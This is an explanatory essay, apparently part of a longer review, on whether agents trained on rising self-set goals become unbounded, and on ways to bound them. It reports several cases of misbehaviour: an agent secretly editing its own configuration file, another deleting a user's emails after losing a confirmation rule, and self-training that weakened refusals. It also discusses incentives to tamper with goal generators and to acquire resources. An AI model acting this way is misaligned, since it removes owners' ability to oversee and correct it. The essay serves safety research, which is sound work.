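The two agents begin to differ at the eleventh rise, when the one with the fixed set-point has nothing left to gain and the other gets a target of 32 and another 2 units of reward for meeting it. If people's highest standards are fixed, people who keep succeeding for long enough should stop or turn to something else. If they keep going, a control theorist can always suppose a still higher set-point, and Bandura's defenders can fairly ask where that one came from. Powers's answer was that people acquire their highest standards by trial and error, under pressure from basic bodily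 needs. That would mean a fixed set-point underlies even those standards, but no record of people raising their targets, however long, can confirm it.

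## Does a rising curriculum produce an agent without limits?

It is hard to tell from a person's behaviour whether a fixed aim lies behind their rising targets. Machines are easier to examine, because engineers know which rule raises the targets and can often switch it off. That makes it possible to test a worrying argument about agents that train on ever-harder goals. The argument has four steps:

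1. The goal generator raises its targets without limit.
2. The trained agent takes on that tendency as its own aim.
3. An agent with ever-rising aims gains from more resources and from avoiding interruption.
4. The agent's goals are therefore not bounded.

A hypothetical gardening robot grows tomatoes in a greenhouse that can yield at most 60 kg a season. Its policy receives a target weight at the start of each season, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if the harvest reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. In simulated training, the goal generator started at 5 kg and added 5 kg after every success, so the target was usually close to the most the robot could grow.

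The owner then uses the trained robot in two greenhouses. In one, the owner switches the generator off and enters a target of 30 kg every season. In the other, the generator keeps running, starting at 30 kg and adding 5 kg after each success.

### Whether the targets rise without limit

With the generator running, a robot that never misses an achievable target takes seven seasons to progress from 30 kg to 60 kg in 5 kg steps, succeeding at each one. The generator then sets 65 kg, the robot fails, and the target stays at 65 kg.

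Many existing systems have a similar ceiling. A maze of fixed size has a longest route, and POET's designers capped the height of its obstacles. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes AdA, an agent that practises in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. The novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's network was too small. Hughes and colleagues call such a system *finitely open-ended*, as opposed to an *infinitely open-ended* system, which would keep producing new things indefinitely.

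A plateau may be temporary. In AdA, a larger network and more tasks both widened the range of environments the agent could handle. Self-play with language models has also stalled with many problems still unsolved, but better methods have overcome some of those stalls.

The first step is more plausible when the goal space can grow. If the gardening robot's generator writes its targets in words, it can follow "harvest 60 kg" with "plant the yard" and "rent the field next door". A fixed list then no longer limits its goals, but land, time and computing power still do. Chen and Li's theorem about endless growth in self-play assumes an infinite supply of theorems, and experiments have shown only finite growth.

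A target can also rise forever without becoming large. If the generator closed half the remaining gap to 60 kg after each success, it would set targets of 30, 45, 52.5, 56.25 kg and so on, never exceeding 60 kg.

### Three places a goal can sit

The second step is ambiguous because "the robot's goal" could mean three things. The *episode goal* is the 30 kg that the policy receives this season. The *selection rule* is that the generator adds 5 kg after a success. The *disposition* is what the trained policy tends to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. The second step is the claim that the selection rule becomes the disposition.

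Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, similarly distinguish between what designers hope for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Their main example is evolution, which favours survival and reproduction. But humans pursue things that used to help with these, such as food and sex, and use birth control to have sex without reproducing. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

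Evolution, then, left humans with tendencies that had worked in the past, not with its own selection rule as an aim. In the gardening robot's training, a tendency to stop at the target and a tendency to harvest as much as possible would have worked almost equally well, because the target was usually close to the robot's maximum. But if the owner enters a low target, such as 10 kg, a robot with the first tendency stops at 10 kg, while a robot with the second continues to 60 kg.

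A robot that tries to harvest as much as possible would ignore its target instead of raising it as the generator does, and it would harvest 60 kg in its first season even with the generator off. But this seems a more plausible way for a rising curriculum to produce a robot that never has enough, because the policy could learn to harvest as much as possible without representing the generator's rule.

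The robot's reward doesn't prevent this, since any harvest above the target still earns 1. A reward that fell when the robot overshot would favour stopping at the target, but only if training included low targets. Margolis and colleagues' running robot, for example, kept practising slow commands as it learned faster ones.

### What experiments show about leftover goals

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Two research groups introduced the term in 2022 with examples from reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of training levels affects it. In one of the paper's mazes, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going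 to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average reward. Training that aims for a high average might never correct such a small loss. A teacher that maximises regret selects the mazes where the mouse misses the cheese, because the mouse's regret is highest there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must also do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

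They tested this in three environments. In two of them, agents trained on randomly sampled levels misgeneralised unless the intended and unintended goals called for different behaviour in about 10% of those levels. Regret-based teachers usually needed a much smaller share. The most robust teacher combined ACCEL, the method that edits earlier levels, with an exact calculation of regret, which is rarely available in practice. It worked even when the share was one in 100,000.

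In one of the three environments, the mouse collected keys and was rewarded for using them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that misgeneralised put too much effort into collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to pursue a resource beyond its use, although it could collect only as many keys as the level contained. In this environment, training with ACCEL worked less well than training on random levels when ACCEL had to estimate regret from the mouse's own results.

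This suggests that a teacher could cause or correct the gardening robot's tendency to harvest too much. A teacher that keeps targets at the edge of the robot's ability makes low targets rare. A regret-maximising teacher would return to low targets that the robot overshot, but only if overshooting reduced the robot's reward.

Goals from early in training can also persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second one. They tested each of these 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

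Agents continued to favour features of their first goal even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals had a feature in common, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. The order of training mattered in some cases, but a model that left it out predicted choices almost as well as one that included it. Each agent had only one training run, and all used the same type of network.

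The preference that persisted in these experiments was for particular objects, not for harder goals. A gardening robot that learned in the same way might keep favoring a crop from its early seasons without ever setting itself a harder goal.

These experiments show that training can leave an agent with unintended goals, but neither used rising targets, so they don't show that a rising curriculum produces a goal that keeps rising. No published experiment appears to have trained agents on rising targets, turned off the target generator and tested whether they stop at a low target. A useful test would train one robot on rising targets and another on the same targets in random order, then check whether each stops at a target of 10 kg.

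### Where the selection rule sits

The effect of switching the generator off also depends on whether the rule that selects goals is separate from the policy.

| Arrangement | Generator off | Generator running |
|---|---|---|
| A separate teacher sets the targets | Only the policy's disposition remains | Targets rise even if the policy simply follows them |
| The agent has its own goal-choosing module | Same result if engineers can remove the module | The agent raises its own targets |
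| One network both sets and pursues targets | The network keeps what it learned about setting harder targets | The same network raises targets and pursues them |

The first two arrangements are more alike than they might seem. CURIOUS, for example, chooses its own goals using a short formula outside the policy. Engineers could delete the formula and enter goals by hand.

Absolute Zero trains one network to both write and solve problems, and the network keeps its ability to write hard problems after training. Nobody has shown that this ability turns into a general aim of making tasks harder. Some agents on the MIT island raised their own targets without a built-in selection rule, but the study didn't compare models with different training, so it can't show whether a curriculum contributed.

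In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent controls part of the process by modifying its own program. In each of 80 rounds, the system selects one or more agents from an archive of earlier versions. Each selected agent analyses its own test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents chose what to improve, but they could not change the rules for selecting agents or maintaining the archive, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* left for future work.

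Other agents have fewer restrictions. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes a case involving OpenClaw, an AI agent program. An agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to SOUL.md, its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. Users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let agents change their configuration, prompts and memory without asking for confirmation.

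Sheth and colleagues took the SOUL.md case from an online guide to agent permissions, so it is an anecdote rather than a controlled experiment. It doesn't show an agent raising its targets, but it suggests how switching a generator off could fail. If the gardening robot could edit the file that contains its target, it could raise the target from 30 kg to 35 kg itself.

### Why more resources could help

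*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would benefit from many of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in papers from 2008 and 2012. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine takes over the planet's resources because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

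In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong optimisation favours these steps because they give an agent more ways to score highly. Human control can rule out some of those ways, so optimisation also favours resisting that control. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether this is inevitable.

For the gardening robot, the value of resources depends on how it counts reward. Suppose it tries to maximise its total reward over 100 seasons and can predict what the generator will do. A second greenhouse would double its maximum harvest to 120 kg.

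| Situation | Rewards over 100 seasons | Rewards lost if the owner shuts it down after season 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator off, one greenhouse | 100 | 50 |
| Generator off, two greenhouses | 100 | 50 |
| Generator running, one greenhouse | 7 | 0 |
| Generator running, two greenhouses | 19 | 0 |
| Generator running, but the robot freezes the target at 30 kg | 100 | 50 |

The rising target does make land more valuable. A second greenhouse adds 12 rewards with the generator running and none with it off. But a robot with a rising target would lose nothing from a shutdown after season 50, because by then it has no achievable targets left. It would also gain much more by freezing its target than by acquiring land. A robot that plans this far ahead has a reason to tamper with its generator to stop the targets from rising, which is a safety problem.

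The third step works better if higher targets earn more reward. If the reward for success equalled the target weight, a robot with one greenhouse would do best by letting the target rise to 60 kg and freezing it there. Over a long enough period, each additional greenhouse would let it freeze the target at a higher level and earn more. Most of the systems described so far don't give more reward for reaching harder goals.

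These incentives also depend on the robot's planning horizon. If it counts only the current season's reward, it gains nothing from land that will be useful next year or from preventing a shutdown in winter, but it could still benefit from taking a neighbour's water this summer. Training with a one-season reward also doesn't guarantee that the robot will ignore later seasons, because a policy's disposition can differ from what its designers intended.

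### When a finite goal leads to endless effort

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that even a finite goal can justify endless effort. A machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has succeeded, so it could keep counting them and acquire more resources to check its count.

Suppose the gardening robot has weighed 30 kg of tomatoes, but there is a 1% chance that the scale was wrong and the harvest is too small. Each further check finds 90% of the remaining errors, and the robot can correct any error it finds. The first check reduces the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, which adds 0.009 to the expected reward. The second adds 0.0009, and the third adds 0.00009. The gain never reaches zero, so if checking carries no penalty, the robot always has a reason to check again, even though all the checks together add no more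 than 0.01.

A small penalty on effort can end this. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the first is worthwhile and the second is not, so the robot stops after one. Training often includes such a penalty. In Brown and Young's mazes, for instance, every step before the goal loses 0.1, and reaching the goal earns 1. But the penalty has to cover everything that matters. If it covers only the robot's own movements, the robot could ask another machine to check the harvest without penalty.

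In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a fixed objective can also be dangerous. They study objectives that evaluate only outcomes, not actions. In their model, designers give a very capable agent an imperfect version of what they want, and the agent finds the policy that scores highest. They prove that, under certain conditions, that policy tends to be catastrophic unless the designers provide an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

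Marklund and colleagues assume in their model that every objective has a highest-ranked outcome, so the model doesn't require targets that rise forever. The gardening robot's 30 kg target can likewise be dangerous if it doesn't account for the neighbours' water supply and the robot is capable enough to take that water. The researchers conclude that avoiding catastrophe with such an objective requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit can also produce valuable results.

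Their result applies to an agent that fully optimises its objective. Maier and colleagues argue that real training never quite produces such an agent, because networks, data and computing time are limited. This makes it harder to predict that a trained robot will pursue its stated objective to an extreme, and harder to guarantee that a robot trained to stop at 30 kg will do so.

The fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the third. A robot with a finite goal can still benefit from more resources. One stuck on a 65 kg target would benefit from a second greenhouse, and one checking a 30 kg harvest would benefit from a better scale.

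### The debate over open-ended AI

The gardening robot is part of a wider debate about systems that keep producing new things. Hughes and colleagues define *open-endedness* from the point of view of an observer who studies a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. The output could consist of designs, discoveries or successive versions of an agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error when an observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the output at a later time T. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions, where E denotes an average:

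- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition requires that something harder to predict always comes later, and the second requires that seeing more of the past improves the prediction. A television showing random static fails the first condition once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. One that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

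These conditions describe what a system produces, so an open-ended system need not contain an agent with open-ended goals. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. During training, it kept discovering strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. But its goal in each game was to win, which it could fully achieve.

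Hughes and colleagues argue that any *artificial superhuman intelligence*, an AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. Such an AI would have to discover things that people don't already know. They accept that a fixed dataset could in principle teach a model to do this, but think collecting one in advance would be very inefficient. They expect that AI will have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, because records of science and technology seldom show the whole process of discovery.

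Hughes and colleagues also consider safety essential to useful open-endedness. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't guide it safely. By the definition above, the system has also stopped being open-ended for them, because they can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues include goal misgeneralisation among the risks, and say that researchers should not try to build powerful open-ended systems while such problems remain unresolved.

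Ecoffet and colleagues emphasised the conflict between creativity and control four years earlier. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they share, which may prevent the discoveries the society needs.

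Evidence from biology suggests that people can sometimes steer open-ended processes. People bred dogs from wolves, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But the cane toads introduced to Australia caused widespread ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few confident recommendations.

They also point out a possible benefit when agents don't inherit the aims of the process that created them. Humans value justice, love and creativity partly because they can look beyond survival and reproduction. If the second step of the argument were true of evolution, people would devote all their effort to having descendants. But the same freedom could make an AI agent's goals harder to predict.

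People disagree about whether open-ended search creates new kinds of safety problem. One view, from a discussion of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, is that it makes familiar problems harder but doesn't change which problems need solving.

Sheth and colleagues disagree. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and argue that a safety test of an open-ended system can become outdated as the system changes. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from an output A, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. The test fails to cover the future if there are later times t′ < t* with

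R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε

As the generator raises the target, the agent's outputs can stop being acceptably safe. For example, an inspector might approve the gardening robot's plan for 35 kg, but a later plan for 60 kg might use pesticides that the inspector never considered. If the generator is off and the target stays at 30 kg, the original inspection is more likely to remain relevant.

Novelty alone doesn't make a system harmful, since a surprising tomato variety can be safe. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability don't imply their similar condition for misalignment, a mismatch with human values. They also say open-ended systems have no fixed objective, but AlphaGo has one and is open-ended under the definition they adopt. Their concerns apply most clearly to agents that can change their own instructions or choose their own tasks.

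Another of their cases shows that an agent can become unsafe while pursuing an ordinary task. An OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from a user's inbox after its software shortened its working memory and discarded an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The user could not stop it remotely. The agent had lost a limit on how to do its task, but nothing in the account suggests it had adopted a more ambitious goal.

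Sheth and colleagues also respond to several objections. Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled test may not last in a less restricted setting. Others value open-ended methods because they can find weaknesses in AI systems, for instance by inventing inputs that make a model fail. Sheth and colleagues agree, but note that the same methods can produce failures nobody has tested for. Others object that safety restrictions may not work, or may slow valuable research. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly. They would accept more freedom in art and games, and want tighter limits where failures could be severe or irreversible.

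## Ways to keep self-set goals bounded

Sheth and colleagues want tighter limits on open-ended systems where failures could be severe. The gardening robot's owner could limit which targets the generator sets, how fast those targets rise, or how much the robot does to reach each one. Limiting one of these does not necessarily limit the others. For example, a robot that does only a modest amount of work each season could still be given a higher target every year.

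### Limits on the goal space

The simplest limit is a fixed range. If the generator can set only targets between 5 and 40 kg, it adds 5 kg after each success until it reaches 40 kg, then stops. Many of the systems described so far have such ranges, including CARL for target masses and POET for obstacle heights. Their designers used these ranges to define the training tasks and did not test them as safety measures. If a robot had learned to harvest as much as possible, a range on its targets wouldn't stop it from harvesting more than the target.

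An aspiration level can be limited in the same way. Chasparis kept it between a fixed minimum and maximum. In the earlier example, the level rose by 1 every round without end. With a maximum of 30, a level that starts at 5 stops rising after 25 rounds.

However, this clamp limits only the agent's standard. After each round, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its action, by an amount proportional to

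payoff × satisfaction

where satisfaction is 1 if the payoff meets the aspiration level and lower if it falls short. With the level clamped at 30, payoffs of 30 and 60 are both fully satisfactory, but the payoff of 60 still strengthens its action twice as much. To make the agent indifferent to anything above 30, a designer would have to clamp the payoff too. Chasparis analysed which outcomes players settle on in coordination games, not whether the clamp makes an agent safer.

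A designer can also forbid part of the goal space. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a distance ε of behaviour that people know to be safe. If a 30 kg harvest is safe and ε is 5 kg, the generator can set targets up to 35 kg. But if the designer adds every successful harvest to the list of safe behaviour, the limit can rise to 60 kg after five additions. Adding them all would also treat success as proof of safety, although the robot might have reached 35 kg by using a harmful pesticide.

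Sheth and colleagues also suggest a budget for how much novelty or complexity can increase from one output to the next. This limits only the rate of increase, so with a budget of 5 kg per season, the target can still go from 30 to 500 kg in 94 seasons. But it gives people time to inspect each step. As an example of growth outpacing inspection, they cite OpenClaw, whose users reportedly shared more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill registry. They offer both suggestions as research directions and tested neither.

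*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) constrains the generator's latent space, the compressed numerical description from which the generator builds training scenarios. The constraint is meant to improve a probabilistic safety guarantee as training proceeds.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) adds interventions to the training environment that return the learner to a safe state when it is about to break a safety rule. Using the same intervention throughout would be enough for safety but would eventually hold the learner back, so a teacher changes the intervention as the learner improves, while the safety rule stays the same.

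### Goals in words

A numeric range can only limit goals that are measured on a scale. A program can check "harvest 60 kg" against a limit, but it can't do the same for "rent the field next door", which has no number. For goals without numbers, designers can write rules in words and have a language model apply them, much as OMNI's filter uses one to judge whether a task is interesting.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) applies rules to tasks that real robots propose for themselves. One model describes what the robot's camera shows, and a language model lists things the robot could do there. Its instructions include a "constitution" with rules against, for example, handling sharp objects, interacting with people or animals, and attempting tasks that need two arms. A language model then reviews each proposed task and either rejects it or decides how to carry it out, for instance with a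 learned policy or by human remote control. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four office buildings, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots at a time.

In tests by Ahn and colleagues, the review step let through 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks. They acknowledge that language models do not guarantee safety, and they added conventional robot controls as another layer of protection. Errors at this rate matter more when a generator keeps proposing goals indefinitely. If 1% of goals are unsuitable and the filter misses them at the rate seen in the tests, about 45 unsuitable goals get through for every 10,000 proposed.

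Better rules can reduce the errors. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), automatic amendments raised one generated constitution's alignment rate on a robot safety benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. But written rules can be too vague to exclude much. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* gives the example of an agent whose only standing instruction is to "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". A written rule also works only while the agent has access to it, as the case of the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails showed.

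### Stopping when practice no longer teaches

A stopping rule ends goal generation when the agent has little left to learn, as measured, for example, by its learning progress. Suppose an agent has 100 goals, can gain at most 1 point of progress on each, and never forgets a skill. Its total progress can't exceed 100, so a generator that stops when a round adds less than 0.5 will stop within about 200 rounds.

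Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tested a stopping rule for language models that write their own problems. After each round of self-play, their system, ATRI, trains a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then checks how well the small model predicts the text of the next round. The *learnable information gain* of round t is

C_t = (average prediction error on round t) − (average prediction error on round t − 1)

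where both errors come from the small model trained on round t − 1. If the new round closely resembles the last one, the gain is near zero. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. For example, if the gains are 0.50, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.03, the threshold is 0.05 and training stops after the fourth.

The researchers applied this rule to 15-round runs of six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse. Average accuracy on a mathematics test was 39.0% at the end of the runs and 46.3% at the points where the rule would have stopped them, after about six rounds on average. Stopping based on results on separate test problems gave 47.0%, so the rule's main advantage is that it doesn't need such problems.

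A growing goal space may never trigger either kind of stopping rule. The information gain falls only if successive rounds become more alike. Wang and colleagues point out that it can rise again when outside data is added, and ATRI can use such data to continue training after the stop. The additional training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 53.6 to 55.7.

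A generator that invents new kinds of goal can have the same effect. If the gardening robot's generator moves from picking tomatoes to planting the yard and then to renting a field, each round's text differs from the last. Learning progress has the same weakness. If each round adds one new goal and the agent masters it, progress is 1 every round, so a threshold of 0.5 never stops the generator.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a model that learns only from its own outputs can't gain information about an outside skill. The proof does not apply when the system receives an outside signal, such as a computer's check of an answer in Absolute Zero or the weight of a real harvest, so it does not guarantee that self-play in such systems will run out of things to learn.

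The rule can also react too late when the type of goal changes. In one run, the researchers switched from mathematics to programming problems. The gain fell below the threshold two rounds after performance peaked when they used a small model trained on the old mathematics problems, but one round before the peak when they used one retrained on the first round of programming problems.

All of these experiments measured accuracy, not safety. A rule of this kind stops practice only when it has become uninformative, so it can let harmful practice continue. For example, it would not stop a robot that was rapidly learning to use a dangerous pesticide, because the robot would still be making progress.

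### Anchoring goals to human examples

People can keep a generator's goals close to what they want by giving it examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, a system that does this by adding human data to R-Zero. Its pool of examples is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions). Before writing a question, the proposer sees between zero and five examples from the pool, chosen at random. When it sees none, it is as unconstrained as in R-Zero. The solver trains on questions of intermediate difficulty from both the proposer and the pool, with extra weight on those from the pool.

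An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on nine tests before training, 53.7 after R-Zero, 55.1 after R-Few with the smaller pool, and 56.7 after R-Few with the larger one. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0. With 4-billion-parameter models, R-Few with the larger pool scored 50.7, above R-Zero's 48.2 but well below the 54.3 from training on the whole collection.

The examples changed the kind of questions the proposer wrote, but the questions still got harder. Under both R-Zero and R-Few, a fixed model tended to fail more often on questions from later in training. R-Zero's questions also became much longer, which seems to explain much of their difficulty, while R-Few's stayed about the same length. Like R-Zero, R-Few rewarded the proposer for matching questions to the current solver's ability.

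Examples from one subject usually improved results most in that subject, so developers could choose examples to steer a model towards physics or economics, for instance. However, the researchers tested R-Few only for performance.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses reference problems to reward the proposer, in addition to checking that each new problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Training on a problem changes the model's parameters slightly, and the *gradient* describes the direction and size of that change. CompassPlay compares the gradient g of a proposed problem with the average gradient g_ref of the reference problems:

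reward = cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|)

The reward is 1 if a problem's gradient and g_ref would change the solver in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has only two parameters and g_ref is (3, 4). A problem with gradient (6, 8) gets a reward of 1, because only the direction counts. One with gradient (0, 5) gets 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.8, and one with gradient (4, −3) gets 0. If the solver succeeded equally often on all three, a reward based on difficulty would be the same for each.

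The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's programming setup, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems. CompassPlay raised average accuracy from 56.9% with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward to 58.4% on programming tests, and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics tests. The mathematics result is less certain, because CompassPlay's three runs varied by about as much as the improvement. CompassPlay also used about a third more computing time.

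An anchor can fail if the proposer sees it. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems in Lean after seeing the theorem whose proof served as the reference. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. With this change, the solver proved as many target theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with a difficulty reward, although the researchers ran each version only once.

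CompassPlay doesn't cap difficulty either. A harder problem gets the same reward as an easier one if it would change the solver in the same direction. The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so it doesn't automatically fade when the solver has little left to learn from the reference problems. The Guide that Bailey and colleagues used to score theorems for relevance also steers the proposer without setting a maximum difficulty.

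### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

The gardening robot's original reward gave it no reason to stop at its target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm for agents that aim for a range instead of a maximum. The user chooses an *aspiration set*, which contains the acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. The agent tries to keep the expected totals inside this set and gains nothing by going beyond it.

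Suppose the robot picks tomatoes twice a season, 10 kg or 30 kg each time, and the owner wants an expected total between 28 and 32 kg. A robot that maximised its harvest would pick 60 kg. Dima and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the totals that remain possible after each action. If the robot first picks 10 kg, the final total can be anywhere from 20 to 40 kg, which includes the owner's range. If it first picks 30 kg, the total will be at least 40 kg, which is too much. The robot therefore picks 10 kg.
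2. It subtracts this amount from the range, leaving an expected 18 to 22 kg for the second picking. Neither 10 nor 30 kg is in that range, so the robot chooses between them at random. If it picks 30 kg with probability p, the expected amount is 10 + 20p, which is in the range when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the robot's first choice for the second picking is 30 kg, the algorithm gives that action the highest probability allowed, 0.6. The expected total is then 10 + 10 + 20 × 0.6 = 32 kg. But the actual harvest is either 20 or 40 kg, both outside the 28 to 32 kg range. The guarantee covers only the average, so an aspiration set doesn't cap individual outcomes. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total vary less.

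The algorithm also removes the robot's reason to keep checking its scale, because another check doesn't help meet the goal if the expected total is already in the range.

The set can cover several quantities at once, such as the harvest and the water used. The algorithm places no limit on anything the user leaves out, so the robot could take the neighbours' water if the set doesn't mention it. When several actions would keep the totals in range, Dima and colleagues use the choice among them to reduce such risks. The agent could prefer actions similar to what people usually do, or avoid states from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against maximising these safety measures too, since that could have unintended effects.

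Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state repeats. They report preliminary signs that a learned version works for a single quantity. Their experiments examined how much computation the method needs and did not test whether the safety preferences prevent harm.

### Who may move the range

In this algorithm, the user sets the initial range. The agent adjusts it from step to step, but only to keep the overall total within the original limits. Dima and colleagues also mention that a higher-level planner could set ranges for a lower-level agent while pursuing a larger objective. It could set 28–32 kg this season, 33–37 kg the next, and so on. Each goal would be satiable, but the sequence would still escalate. Penalizing the agent for a raised target would remove its reward for raising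 the range, but wouldn't stop another program from raising it.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes rules for who can change a goal. Each agent has five layers of goals: a fixed safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement goal based on experience, and the current task. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but not override it.

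When the owner sets no new goal, the agent can adopt one itself only if the goal stays within limits the owner has approved, requires no new permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the mission or increase in the agent's autonomy. For example, the gardening robot could decide to spend the winter replaying failed harvests but could not rent a field on its own.

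This is a proposed design and includes no experiment. Its conditions limit the set of goals and the effort spent on each one, but only if something outside the agent's control enforces them. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its configuration file could remove the conditions.

### Switching the generator off

People can also use a goal generator only during training, then remove it, stop the agent's learning and supply the goals themselves. This is easy with a goal-conditioned policy such as CARL's. AutoRT's robots normally propose tasks, but its instructions also have a place for a human command.

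Switching the generator off stops it from setting new targets, but it doesn't undo what the agent has learned. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of several models before and after self-training. The Absolute Zero models became less safe, even though they had trained only on programming problems. When the researchers repeated the training of two models and tested them every ten steps, safety tended to decline throughout the 200 steps. These comparisons don't show that rising difficulty caused the decline, because no model trained on similar problems of fixed difficulty. Whatever the cause, the agent needs a new safety test after self-training, even if the generator has been removed.

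Freezing the model's parameters may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent whose underlying model never changed but which kept a summary of useful strategies from earlier tasks. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

In a separate test, leading models with records of past customer interactions often chose whatever had earned good feedback before, such as offering refunds that nobody had requested. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also studies agents with a fixed model and a growing memory. Some practised only harmless household tasks before researchers tested them on harmful instructions. To stop an agent from changing after deployment, its owner would therefore have to freeze or regularly check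 its memory as well as its parameters.

The drawback of freezing an agent is that it stops learning. If someone froze the toy model's learner at a skill of 6, it would never reach the 10 it could have reached with the generator running. A frozen gardening robot couldn't teach itself to grow a new crop. Its owner could periodically retrain a copy in simulation with the generator on, then test that copy before using it, but this takes time and requires a simulation that resembles the real greenhouse.

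Because the proposals limit different things, an owner could combine several of them. The table compares them and shows what researchers have tested.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range or clamped aspiration level | Set of goals or the agent's standard | How the agent pursues a goal, and whether it overshoots | Performance tests and theory |
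| Forbidden region | Set of goals | Steady expansion if the list of safe behaviour grows | Sheth and colleagues did not test it |
| Rules in words | Set of goals | Unsuitable goals that the filter misses | Safety test: AutoRT's filter rejected 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks |
| Novelty or complexity budget | Rate of rise | How high goals eventually go | Sheth and colleagues did not test it |
| Stopping rule | How long goal generation continues | Harmful but informative goals, and goal spaces that keep growing | Performance tests only |
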